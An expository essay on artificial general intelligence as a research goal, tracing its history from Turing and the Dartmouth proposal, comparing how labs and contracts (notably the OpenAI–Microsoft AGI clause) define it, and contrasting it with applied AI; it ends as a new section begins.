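# Artificial general intelligence as a goal, and how it differs from applied AI

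## The origins of the goal and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches human ability across most or all intellectual tasks. Several large AI companies say they aim to build it, each with its own definition. Most AI built since the 1950s is narrow AI, competent at one task or a small family of tasks, such as reading handwriting or playing chess. Applied AI, which people often treat as a synonym for narrow AI, is the use of AI for a particular practical purpose and is judged by whether it serves that purpose. The name "AGI" dates from 1997, but the goal is older than the field of AI.

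### Intelligence as a whole

The British mathematician Alan Turing wrote about the goal before anyone had named the field. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered the question "Can machines think?" too vague to be worth discussing and replaced it with the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

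The players type their answers, which hides their voices and bodies, so the interrogator can judge only their intellect. The questions can cover almost any subject, and Turing's examples include a request for a sonnet, a chess endgame and the sum of 34957 and 70764. He expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes. He also hoped that machines would "compete with men in all purely intellectual fields".

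Turing acknowledged a very strong objection to his imitation game, which is that a machine might lose only because it thinks very differently from a person. He replied only that the objection would not matter if a machine did win. Winning is therefore evidence of intelligence, but losing is weak evidence against it. Pennachin and Goertzel read the test the same way in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of a 2007 book. They add that people would fail the reverse test, since nobody can pass for a pocket calculator.

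Turing also had reason to think that one machine might do everything, because a digital computer can imitate any machine that moves in discrete steps. Nobody needs to build new hardware for each new kind of calculation, but somebody still has to write a new program for each job, so this generality is weaker than it sounds. Turing estimated that sixty people working at his pace might write the program for the imitation game in fifty years. He preferred to build a simple "child" machine and teach it. Roughly, AGI research tries to close the gap between a computer that can run any program and a system that can find out for itself what to do.

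The name "artificial intelligence" comes from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, in which McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed that ten men work for two months at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. They conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They proposed to work on language, forming abstractions, "problems now reserved for humans" and machines that improve themselves. None of these aims concerned a particular product or industry. They also guessed that creativity adds some randomness, guided by intuition, to otherwise orderly thought. They thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of the problems in a single summer.

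A well-known early attempt at general intelligence was the General Problem Solver (GPS), which Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began in 1957. A person gave it a starting position, a goal and a list of permitted moves. The program looked for a difference between the position and the goal, then for a move that would reduce it. If something blocked that move, the program made removing the obstacle a subgoal and repeated the procedure until it reached subgoals that simple rules of thumb could handle.

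GPS solved puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With three discs, the largest needs to move, but the two above it block it. Clearing those two becomes the subgoal, which in turn requires moving the smallest first. GPS also solved puzzles such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where each letter stands for a digit. Pennachin and Goertzel object that it learned nothing from solving them, and that its rigidity limited the problems it could handle. The procedure was general, but people had to translate each new problem into a form that suited it.

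John McCarthy, the first-named author of the Dartmouth proposal, reached a similar verdict in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He put GPS among the schemes whose inventors believed any problem would fit and published dated predictions based on that belief. In 1965, Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

### The turn to specialised systems

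By the early 1970s the predictions looked bad, and Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science there, asked an outsider for his opinion. James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician, spent two months reading and talking to researchers. In his survey *Artificial Intelligence*, which the Council published in 1973, Lighthill (1972) judged two parts of the field respectable and a third, between them, doubtful. The first, advanced automation, replaced people with machines for specific purposes and should be judged like any other engineering. The second, computer modelling of the brain and nervous system, belonged to biology and psychology and should be tested against their data. The doubtful part was a "bridge" that he called building robots, meaning devices that mimic human abilities such as common-sense problem solving without doing a useful job. The case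 for AI as a single subject depended on this work, which he thought was failing. A general-purpose program seemed to him "as remote as ever".

Lighthill's main technical reason was the combinatorial explosion. If a program has ten options at each step, there are ten billion possible ten-step plans, and a faster computer can search only a step or two further. Lighthill found that programs avoided the explosion only when programmers had built in a great deal of human knowledge about the particular problem. His example of success was DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds from mass-spectrometer readings, thanks to a very careful study of how the two relate.

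McCarthy replied that Lighthill's scheme left out AI's main subject, the study of problem solving independent of its uses and of how brains do it. He also thought Lighthill had mistaken an open research problem for a disappointment. Nobody yet knew a good general way to represent knowledge of the world in a program, and much of the field was working on that problem.

In the following years, DENDRAL's approach grew into an expert-systems industry. Engineers interviewed a specialist, wrote down the answers as several hundred if-then rules, and had a program chain the rules to reach a diagnosis or a recommendation. Such a system could be very good within its subject but had no rules to apply outside it. In the online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence*, Wang (2007), a long-standing AGI researcher, dates the mainstream's move to domain-specific problems to the 1970s and 1980s and attributes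 it partly to the difficulty of the original problem.

The most famous specialised system, IBM's Deep Blue, could only play chess. In May 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula that engineers had tuned with the help of strong players. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* lists chess, medical diagnosis, forecasting and driving as fields where machines made much more progress than they did toward human-like intelligence.

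Both sides of the 1970s argument had made claims about chess that Deep Blue helps us judge. Lighthill had held that the intelligence in a chess program was human, since people devised the scoring formula, and that the computer contributed speed and reliability. That description still fits Deep Blue fairly well, although the programs he knew played only at the level of an English county club. McCarthy had expected master-level play to require a grasp of the patterns that players call chess ideas, not just better search. He was largely wrong, because fast search with a good scoring formula was enough.

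Once a machine can do a task, people stop regarding it as a sign of intelligence, as happened with chess. Researchers call this pattern the AI effect. Turing had already encountered it in 1950. He wrote that when sceptics are told how a machine might do something it supposedly never could, they find the method "really rather base". He compared the search for the real mind to peeling an onion, where each function that someone explains mechanically is a skin to be removed, and there may be nothing at the centre.

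Critics who thought less of chess as a test of intelligence after Deep Blue were learning from the result. A person who plays like a grandmaster can also hold a conversation and learn a new trade, so among people the game is decent evidence of wider ability. Deep Blue played at that level without those other abilities, which showed that the inference doesn't carry over to machines. The reaction to chess therefore differs from that of a critic who would reject any mechanism, who can fairly be accused of moving the goalposts.

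### How the term arose

By the 1990s, "AI" mostly meant specialised software, so people still pursuing the field's original goal of general intelligence needed another name for it. According to Wang, many in the field see "AGI" as simply the original "AI", with "general" added to distinguish it from specialised work.

The first known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper on arms races. Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, feared that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would make military standoffs unstable. He defined advanced AI as systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain that could acquire general knowledge, reason with it, and be used in almost any phase of "industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. They did not have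 to resemble a brain or be conscious, as long as they could replace people at jobs from running a mine to planning a battle.

Gubrud's use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" went unnoticed, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, came up with it again without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel knew that title was too controversial, so he emailed friends for something better. He didn't love Legg's suggestion but liked the alternatives less. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from a Google DeepMind group that includes Legg, dates the suggestion to 2001, while Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, remembers it as 2002 or so. Goertzel has since criticized all three words, most usefully "general", because every real system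 will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

Unlike Gubrud's definition, the one in the resulting book, as Burnell and colleagues quote it, does not require human-level ability. It covers systems that understand themselves reasonably well, have "autonomous self-control", can solve many kinds of complex problem in many settings, and can learn to deal with problems that were unknown to them when they were built. A machine that operated autonomously and kept mastering new kinds of problem, at about the standard of a bright ten-year-old, could meet the 2007 definition but fall well short of Gubrud's.

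The word "general" has also caused confusion. Critics sometimes take it to mean able to solve every problem, but Wang says no AGI researcher has proposed that aim. Today it commonly means able to solve every problem that humans can solve, though some theorists use it to mean every problem that a computer could solve in principle. Wang and Goertzel wrote in 2007 of "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience", which emphasizes what a system could learn over what it can do now.

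### Scope, purpose and mind

People run together three contrasts in this area, and the muddle does real damage to arguments about progress.

"Narrow" and "general" describe a system's scope, and a narrow system can perform very well. One example is an automatic aircraft landing system that Lighthill had praised. It was built with conventional control engineering, and it satisfied its regulator that its failure rate was below one in ten million. McCarthy pointed out that this was possible because radio signals gave the aircraft's exact position and the runway was straight and clear. Landing on an unprepared dirt strip, which the system would have to find by sight and which might have cows on it, was a different problem.

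The distinction between applied and basic work is about purpose and is independent of scope. A chess program can be very narrow and have no practical use; McCarthy valued chess as an experimental subject, much as geneticists value the fruit fly. A fully general system could be used entirely for applied work, and Gubrud's definition describes such a system.

The philosopher John Searle drew the contrast between weak and strong AI in 1980. In his usage, weak AI treats the computer as a tool for studying the mind, while strong AI is the thesis that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. To argue against strong AI, he imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man matches the shapes of the characters against the book and returns answers so good that the people take him for a Chinese speaker, yet he understands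 nothing. Searle argued that a computer does only what the man does, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding. The usual reply is that the man is only a component, and that the whole system of man and book might understand Chinese even though he does not.

Turing had faced an earlier version of this objection from the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing answered that, by this standard, nobody could know that any other person thinks. Whether a machine is conscious is a separate question from whether it is AGI as Gubrud defined it, because a machine could do all human intellectual work without being conscious. People still confuse the two questions because the futurist Ray Kurzweil and others used "strong AI" to mean roughly what "AGI" means now. Goertzel gives this as one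 reason for avoiding the phrase "strong AI".

### The parts of the goal

The early texts contain at least five separable aims, including breadth and human-level performance. Breadth is the range of tasks a system can handle, and Turing's test already covers it by letting the questioner ask about anything. Human level is how well the system performs those tasks, but the term means little until someone specifies which humans, since a typical adult and the best specialist in each field set very different standards.

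Autonomy is the extent to which a system decides its own steps, acts and corrects itself without a person directing it. The imitation game barely tests this, since the machine only has to answer when asked. Autonomy is prominent in the 2007 definition.

A self-contained system performs its tasks without any contribution from people, outside tools or task-specific software. Lighthill's remark about chess was a complaint that chess programs were not self-contained. GPS was not self-contained either, because people had to describe each problem for it.

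The last aim is to produce new solutions and explanations that nobody gave the system. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1842 that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, had "no pretensions to originate anything". Turing doubted that people could be sure of their own originality either, since a new idea may have grown from something they were taught. He added that machines often surprised him, and that knowing a fact does not mean seeing all its consequences at once. However, a program may produce a correct solution without an explanation, so that nobody knows why it is correct.

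In present-day AI systems, a model is the trained network itself, apart from the software around it. The harness is that software, which feeds the model its inputs, stores its memory and carries out its actions. An agent is a model set up to take actions over many steps toward a goal. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems.

The boundary of a system is partly a matter of choice. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose the inner workings and the parts may be hard to separate. They concede that the same model will then seem more intelligent in a better harness, which is awkward, like concluding that a person becomes cleverer by picking up a calculator.

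## How laboratories, contracts and charters define the goal

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind write in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that human-level AGI has gone in a decade from far-fetched speculation to a concrete target for many of the largest AI organisations. Those organisations define the target differently. Each has kept some of the aims that the early writers combined, such as breadth and autonomy, and dropped others.

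Charters and contracts are good evidence of what a company has promised and what follows legally if it succeeds, but much weaker evidence of what its staff are building. In 2019 OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, said that building a product to cover its costs "would mean changing our focus", but six years later it and Microsoft said jointly that they were well placed to "continue building great products".

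### The wording of the OpenAI Charter

OpenAI's Charter, a short statement of principles published in April 2018, gives the organization's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is probably the best-known definition in the industry, but nearly all of its terms are open to interpretation.

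"Highly autonomous" excludes software that makes workers far more productive but needs a person to direct each step. OpenAI did not specify how autonomous a system must be, so it is unclear whether one that works alone for a week and then needs a person to check the result would count.

"Outperform" is stricter than "match". Under a literal reading, a system exactly as good as a human accountant would not meet the standard for accountancy, unless being cheaper counts as performing better. OpenAI also did not specify which humans the system must outperform. Fletcher and Khan (2026), of Salford Business School, point out in *Pathways to AGI* that definitions like this one could refer to the best person at each task, a person picked at random, or some average.

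"Most economically valuable work" is the hardest part of the definition to apply, because the result depends on whether one counts jobs or their value. In an economy of eight cleaners who earn $25,000 each and two lawyers who earn $200,000 each, a system that outperforms the lawyers but cannot clean has mastered a fifth of the jobs but two thirds of the work by value. Once a machine does legal work cheaply, legal work is worth less and cleaning makes up more of the total, so a system that met the definition one year could fall short of it the next.

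The definition isn't limited to desk work, so a strict reader would also expect robots that can clean. People easily loosen the definition when they restate it. Fortune (2025), for example, summarised it as doing most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks "as well or better than a human", which leaves out manual labour and requires only that the system match a human.

The definition also doesn't require a system to be able to learn, so one could meet it using only the skills its developers had trained into it. Because OpenAI wrote "systems" in the plural, a large collection of specialised programs might qualify even if none of them was general.

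OpenAI has used other definitions. In the July 2019 announcement of its partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI (2019) described AGI as a system that could master a field "to the world-expert level", and master more fields than any one person. That is a much higher standard than outperforming humans at most paid work, since most paid workers are not world experts. OpenAI's undated page *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI only as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

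The wording matters because OpenAI made a promise that depends on it. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Someone therefore has to forecast when a rival will achieve something nobody has defined exactly, and also judge the rival's values. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements and names no outside judge, so the pledge shows what OpenAI intended in 2018 but would be hard to enforce.

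In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which repeated the company's mission without defining AGI. He wrote that OpenAI expected to need periods of collaboration with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems, which is a softer commitment than a promise to stop competing. The German news site heise online, in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), presents the new document as less about a future AGI and more about present concerns.

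### Other definitions

Google DeepMind's definition, as Fletcher and Khan quote it, is "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". A system therefore only has to match humans, and manual work is excluded. The definition doesn't require autonomy, so a system that only answered questions might satisfy it. Tasks count whether or not anyone pays for them, so chess and consoling a friend count again.

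Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, has said that AGI often means the point at which an AI matches human performance at "all tasks". This standard is much stricter than one requiring only most tasks, because a single lasting weakness would disqualify a system.

According to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, finds the term "AGI" too close to science fiction. He prefers "powerful AI", which he pictures as a country of geniuses in a data centre. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* says that powerful AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and could complete tasks lasting days or weeks alone, asking for clarification as a good employee would.

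Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, prefers the term "transformative AI" and has a test for it. An AI agent does a job without revealing that it is an AI, and passes if the employer then hires it. AI becomes transformative when it can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. Fletcher and Khan note that this is close to OpenAI's definition. Mann's is more exact because he specifies the fraction of jobs and how to weight them, and because the employer's hiring decision sets the human standard.

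The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs puzzle-like benchmarks for AI, instead defines AGI by how a system acquires skills. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes it as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Suppose a company trained a system on detailed records of every existing office job, and it did all of them well but could not learn a new one. It would have a good claim to be AGI under Google DeepMind's wording but none under ARC Prize's. The reverse would be true of a system that learned quickly but had not yet learned any trade.

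| Definition | What the system must match | Which humans | Autonomy | Learn or perform | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter | Most economically valuable work, which it must do better | Unspecified | "Highly" autonomous, with no scale | Perform | Nobody named in the Charter; OpenAI later chose its own board |
| Google DeepMind, as Fletcher and Khan quote it | Most cognitive tasks; a tie is enough | Unspecified | Not required | Perform | Nobody named |
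| Anthropic's "powerful AI" | Intellectual work in most relevant fields, which it must do better | Nobel Prize winners | Works alone for days or weeks | Perform | Nobody named |
| ARC Prize | The ability to acquire any human skill | "A human"; its latest test uses the median of players from the general public | Not in the definition, though its latest test comes without instructions | Learn, as efficiently as a human | Nobody named; ARC Prize does not treat a top score on its own test as proof |

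### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For almost seven years, a lot of money depended on what "AGI" meant. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and announced that the two would "deliver on the promise of artificial general intelligence" (Microsoft, 2019). OpenAI was more careful in its own announcement, stating that Microsoft would receive a licence to "some of our pre-AGI technologies".

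The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in the trial of *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over the future of OpenAI. According to the news item *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the companies copied the Charter's definition almost word for word. The only visible change is from "systems" to "a highly autonomous system". On a strict reading, a collection of specialised programs would no longer qualify, though the drafters may not have meant anything by the change.

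Under a rule quoted by VentureBeat, the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board would apply the definition and determine when the company had "attained AGI". Such a system would then be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". Huxiu explains the clause as a way to protect the Charter's promise. In its account, investors could profit from everything short of AGI, but AGI itself would be too important for one company to own.

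The arrangement also let OpenAI end Microsoft's rights by declaring that it had reached AGI. Fortune reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI would do so too early. Musk, who was not a party to the contract, tried to use the same provision. Fletcher and Khan cite his court filings, which claimed that GPT-4 and two later versions of it were already a form of AGI. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Charter's wording, because those models mostly answered prompts and did not outperform people at most paid work.

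Press reports describe the next version of the clause, but neither company has made a statement about it. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes a December 2024 report by The Information, a technology news site, about an undisclosed 2023 agreement. Under that agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the same report differently, with the profits as an extra condition on top of outperforming humans at most commercially valuable work. If profit were the only condition, a very successful narrow product could count as AGI.

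The figure makes sense as a commercial term. OpenAI had capped its early investors' returns, so systems that could pay those returns in full would mark a natural end to the investors' special rights. But it makes very little sense as a definition of intelligence. Fletcher and Khan ask what it would mean for the AI itself to "generate" the profit. If ordinary product income counts, they argue, the condition is just a length of time, perhaps ten years judging by sales of Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

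In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure. OpenAI (2025) published a joint statement that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The statement does not name the panel's members or the standard they would apply. A verdict would have had large effects:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its position as the only cloud company offering direct programming access to OpenAI's models, lasted until AGI.
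- OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft would stop once the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at verification or in 2030, whichever came first.

The new agreement also reduced what was at stake. It let Microsoft use OpenAI's models and products through 2032 even if they counted as AGI, and pursue AGI itself, alone or with other partners. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, had called AGI "not a super useful term" two months earlier, and that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had been dismissive of companies declaring for themselves that they had reached it.

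On 27 February 2026, as OpenAI announced new funding and partners, OpenAI and Microsoft said that "the contractual definition of AGI" and the process for determining it had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). A definition was therefore still in force, but they did not quote it.

Two months later the companies amended the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) listed the new terms on 27 April in identical statements, which do not use the word "AGI". Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, subject to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

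Willison concluded from the phrase about technology progress that the clause was dead, and he is very probably right. The exclusive licence is gone and the payments now have an end date, so a declaration of AGI would change little. The companies did not mention the rights to research methods, so their statements alone do not rule out a surviving trigger there. However, Huxiu reports that when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" in September 2026, he told them the term was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement.

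### Whether the vagueness matters

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026), a researcher in business administration, argues that better AI will not settle what AGI is. Aguilera Briones first observes that the leading definitions measure different things. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" grades how well a system performs and over how wide a range. Another proposal compares a system's mental abilities with those of a well-educated adult, while ARC Prize's approach measures how efficiently a system learns. A system can therefore pass one of these tests and fail another without either test being wrong.

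Aguilera Briones then draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who in the 1950s described "essentially contested concepts" such as democracy. People who use these words competently go on disagreeing about how to apply them, because the words both describe something and praise it. To call a country democratic is partly to approve of it, so people with different values will draw the line in different places however much they learn about the country. Aguilera Briones thinks "intelligence" works in a similar way. The paper leaves open whether AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions, particularly that the rival parties agree on an example of it. The argument depends only on the prediction that evidence about what systems can do won't end the dispute.

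If that is right, whoever sets the definition decides when people can say that AGI has arrived, which can affect company valuations and trigger or delay regulation. Aguilera Briones therefore wants anyone relying on a definition to ask who wrote it, who gains from it, who certifies the result and who may change the rule. As Aguilera Briones accepts, a company's interest in a definition does not make it false, but it is a reason not to make that definition a public standard without outside checks.

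To show how much the choice of definition matters, Aguilera Briones took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and assessed it under five families of definition. The systems qualified only under the performance-based family. They did not qualify under three others, and the result under the economic family was undetermined without evidence that AI was replacing labour. The exercise is an illustration more than a test, since one person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025.

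AI has improved a great deal since those sources were published, which allows a small test of the prediction. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has now beaten the typical human player's efficiency on almost every level of ARC Prize's latest benchmark, but ARC Prize, which designed the test, still does not call the model AGI. The foundation did not change its standard in response to the result, since it had said at the benchmark's launch that a top score would not be proof of AGI.

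Still, a convention can sometimes settle a long disagreement over a word. Astronomers argued over what counted as a planet until 2006, when they voted on a definition. Some still object, but the vote produced a rule for textbooks and star charts. Much of the dispute over AGI could end the same way if the parties agreed on which humans and which tasks to use. Aguilera Briones replies that a convention would not be enough for governance, because somebody would still have to certify results and answer for them.

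The Microsoft agreement only partly supports the claim that vagueness serves the people who use the term. In a mission statement, a vague word can attract staff and investors without committing the company to a date or a test. In the contract it was a problem, because OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one. The companies reportedly tried a profit figure, then an outside panel, and finally calendar dates. Fletcher and Khan make the related point that a threshold with money attached may reward delay and ambiguity about what a system can do. That is a good reason to keep the term out of contracts, but it can still be useful as a name for a research goal.

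Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, answers the complaint that AGI is too vague to aim at by arguing that a destination can give a clear direction from afar even if it looks vague from close by. A driver leaving Marseille for Paris can follow the signs for hundreds of kilometres without knowing whether "Paris" means the cathedral or the ring road. That question comes up only near the end of the drive, and it doesn't show that the driver was lost before then.

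This fits the history fairly well. Deep Blue and the expert systems before it meet none of the definitions in the table. When systems were that far from the goal, progress under any of the definitions meant handling more kinds of task with less help. The choice of definition matters now because some systems meet one and not another. Irving's point therefore answers the charge that the goal was always empty, but it doesn't help a court or an expert panel decide whether a particular system has reached it, which is Aguilera Briones's main concern.

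Different definitions of the goal also sometimes called for different research, which the comparison with a journey leaves out. In 2019 François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC tests, objected that with enough training data, developers could get a system to perform well on a task and still learn little about whether it could handle a new one. A developer who accepted the Charter's definition had good reason to collect that data anyway, because the resulting system would do more paid work, while one who accepted Chollet's would have looked for ways to make systems learn from less data.

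## How the goal differs from putting AI to practical use

Collecting data on paid work sounds like applied AI, and getting a system to learn from less data sounds like AGI research. Either could be the other, though. A developer may care about paid work only as a test of how general a system is, and a factory owner may want a robot that learns from little data because factory data is expensive. Scope and purpose vary independently, which gives four combinations:

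| | For a practical purpose | To find something out |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | A protein-structure predictor that a drug company uses | A Go-playing program that tests a method of learning |
| **General** | An assistant that drafts letters, plans meetings and writes code in an office | Research on a system that could learn any new kind of task |

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. The same laboratory's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, although there was no practical need for a better Go player.

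People who contrast "AGI" with "applied AI" are usually comparing the bottom right of this table with the top left, which makes some bad inferences seem natural. A company can start selling an office assistant and still pursue generality, and the assistant's revenue is weak evidence of how general it is. AlphaFold was a great scientific success, but it did little to widen the range of tasks a single system could do.

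The grid is a rough simplification. Scope is a matter of degree, so an AI office assistant can be more general than AlphaFold without being AGI. Purpose depends more on the project than on the software, since a laboratory can study how a model learns while a law firm uses the same model to summarise contracts. People also move between the cells. Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who spent years on humanoid robots, co-founded the company that sells the Roomba vacuum cleaner.

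### What each aim asks of a system

An applied system succeeds if it helps with a particular task, which it can do even if it is wrong fairly often. In *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, Nilsson (2010) describes Gideon, a program that helps doctors diagnose infectious diseases. Its makers reported that in a trial with 495 patients, the correct disease was on Gideon's list in over 94 per cent of cases and at the top in over 75 per cent. The higher figure is more relevant for a doctor who reads the whole list and orders tests. Without a doctor, the program would have to act on its top answer and would be wrong up to a quarter of the time.

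In 2005, Nilsson proposed measuring progress toward the general goal by the fraction of people's paid jobs that machines can do acceptably. This test rewards breadth, because a machine that does one job superbly barely raises the fraction.

The two aims differ most over tasks that nobody planned for. People who commission an applied system can list what it is for, and when something else comes up, the system should often stop and call a person. In the 1970s and 1980s, potential sponsors asked Nilsson exactly what his proposed robots would do, and the answer "general purpose" seldom satisfied them.

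In 1996 he turned that answer into a challenge to build a robot that could run errands in an ordinary office building for a year without going back to the factory for reprogramming. The people in the building would know only what the robot could sense and how it could move, and they would ask it to do whatever seemed reasonable. Its programmers would not have thought of some of these jobs, so the robot would have to plan or learn how to do them.

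Nilsson thought the team behind STAIR, a Stanford robot, was working toward this. The team trained it on thousands of labelled pictures of a few common objects, such as mugs and cereal bowls, then had it pick up things it had not seen before, including keys, toothbrushes and a coil of wire. It succeeded 87.8 per cent of the time. STAIR generalised to new objects but not to new tasks, since picking things up was the job its builders had always intended for it.

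Designers of applied AI choose which decisions to leave to people, and they consider more than what the system can do. Thomas Rindfleisch, an expert in medical computing whom Nilsson quotes, said that doctors had to stay in charge of final decisions so that the software could avoid regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration. A system that needed a doctor's help would not count as AGI under a definition like OpenAI's, which requires high autonomy.

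AGI is a goal that could in principle be reached, although definitions differ on what would count as reaching it. Applied AI is a series of projects, each finished, apart from maintenance, when the tool works well enough to be worth its cost. Practical use can also keep growing if progress toward AGI stops. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI task will fall at least fourfold a year if recent trends hold. At a fourfold annual drop, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, even if the best systems never became more capable.

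### Whether the aim is to reproduce human ability

In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) treated human-like generality as the field's real prize. He argued that AI, after its long turn to specialised "performance programs", was starting to shift back toward general competence. He thought general programs would use the specialised ones as tools, much as people do, so he didn't want researchers to abandon them. He called systems that could learn to use programs this way "habile".

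He was wrong about the timing, and fifteen years later he still classed most of the laboratory projects he surveyed as "niche" systems. The design has held up much better, because much of the usefulness of today's agents comes from the search engines, calculators and other software they can run.

Brooks (2018) had a similar view of the history but was less impressed by the new name. In a lecture at Oxford, he called the AGI movement's attempt to set itself apart "a little bit of over marketing", because AI researchers had already been trying to build a complete intelligent entity.

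Pat Hayes and Ken Ford, of the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, rejected the field's original goal of human-level AI. They pointed out that programs already beat people in many areas, so the target was in some ways too modest. They also noted that aeroplanes fly without mimicking birds and that there is no shortage of humans. Nilsson replied that employers would always want something cheaper than people, and that scientists would go on modelling the brain's functions to understand it. His economic argument is a good prediction about incentives, but it isn't a reason to copy the way people think, because an employer who wants the accounts done doesn't care whether the machine does them as a person would.

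AGI researchers need not try to imitate the human brain. *Artificial General Intelligence*, the 2007 book that made the name known, says in its preface that the systems it describes do not necessarily aim to emulate the brain. The book prefers "artificial general intelligence" to "human-level intelligence" partly because a person's competence varies so much from task to task that the human level is hard to define.

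Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland who studies how people use computers, distinguishes two goals of AI research: emulating humans and producing useful applications. He sees value in both but thinks that designers who start from emulation often make worse products. A dishwasher, for example, cleans plates very well without having hands or standing at a sink. But his distinction doesn't match the one between general and narrow AI, because "emulation" can mean having a human range of abilities or just a human manner. A lifelike robot receptionist with ten stock phrases would emulate people but have an extremely narrow range of abilities.

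Michael Jordan, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made a similar complaint in his 2018 essay *Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*. He distinguished "human-imitative AI" from intelligence augmentation, in which computers extend what people can do, as a search engine does. He also distinguished it from intelligent infrastructure, the networks of data and devices that support services such as transport and medicine.

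Jordan's main example was an ultrasound scan during his wife's pregnancy. It showed white spots around the heart of the fetus, which are markers for Down syndrome, and a geneticist put the risk at one in twenty. Jordan found that the statistics came from a study that used a lower-resolution machine, and he concluded that the spots were probably noise that the newer machine could pick up. The medical system needed a way to track where its numbers came from and when they applied. In Jordan's view, human-imitative AI is neither necessary nor sufficient for solving such problems.

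Jordan is surely right that catching the error didn't require an AI with general intelligence. A note of the machine's resolution, attached to the statistics, might have been enough. But the person who caught it was good at statistics, got curious and looked up the study. An AI with the same general ability might have caught it too, so the example is less one-sided than Jordan made it seem.

Grosz (2019), in *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan's article "Artificial Intelligence"*, read Jordan's essay as showing that many people had failed to separate foundational understanding from engineering and had lost sight of how rich human intelligence is. Separating the two leaves room for both, so a scientist can study human intelligence for its own sake, as long as nobody assumes the results will solve a hospital's data problems.

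### Whether the whole field should aim at AGI

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object to making AGI the field's guiding goal, however it is defined. They describe six "traps" that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

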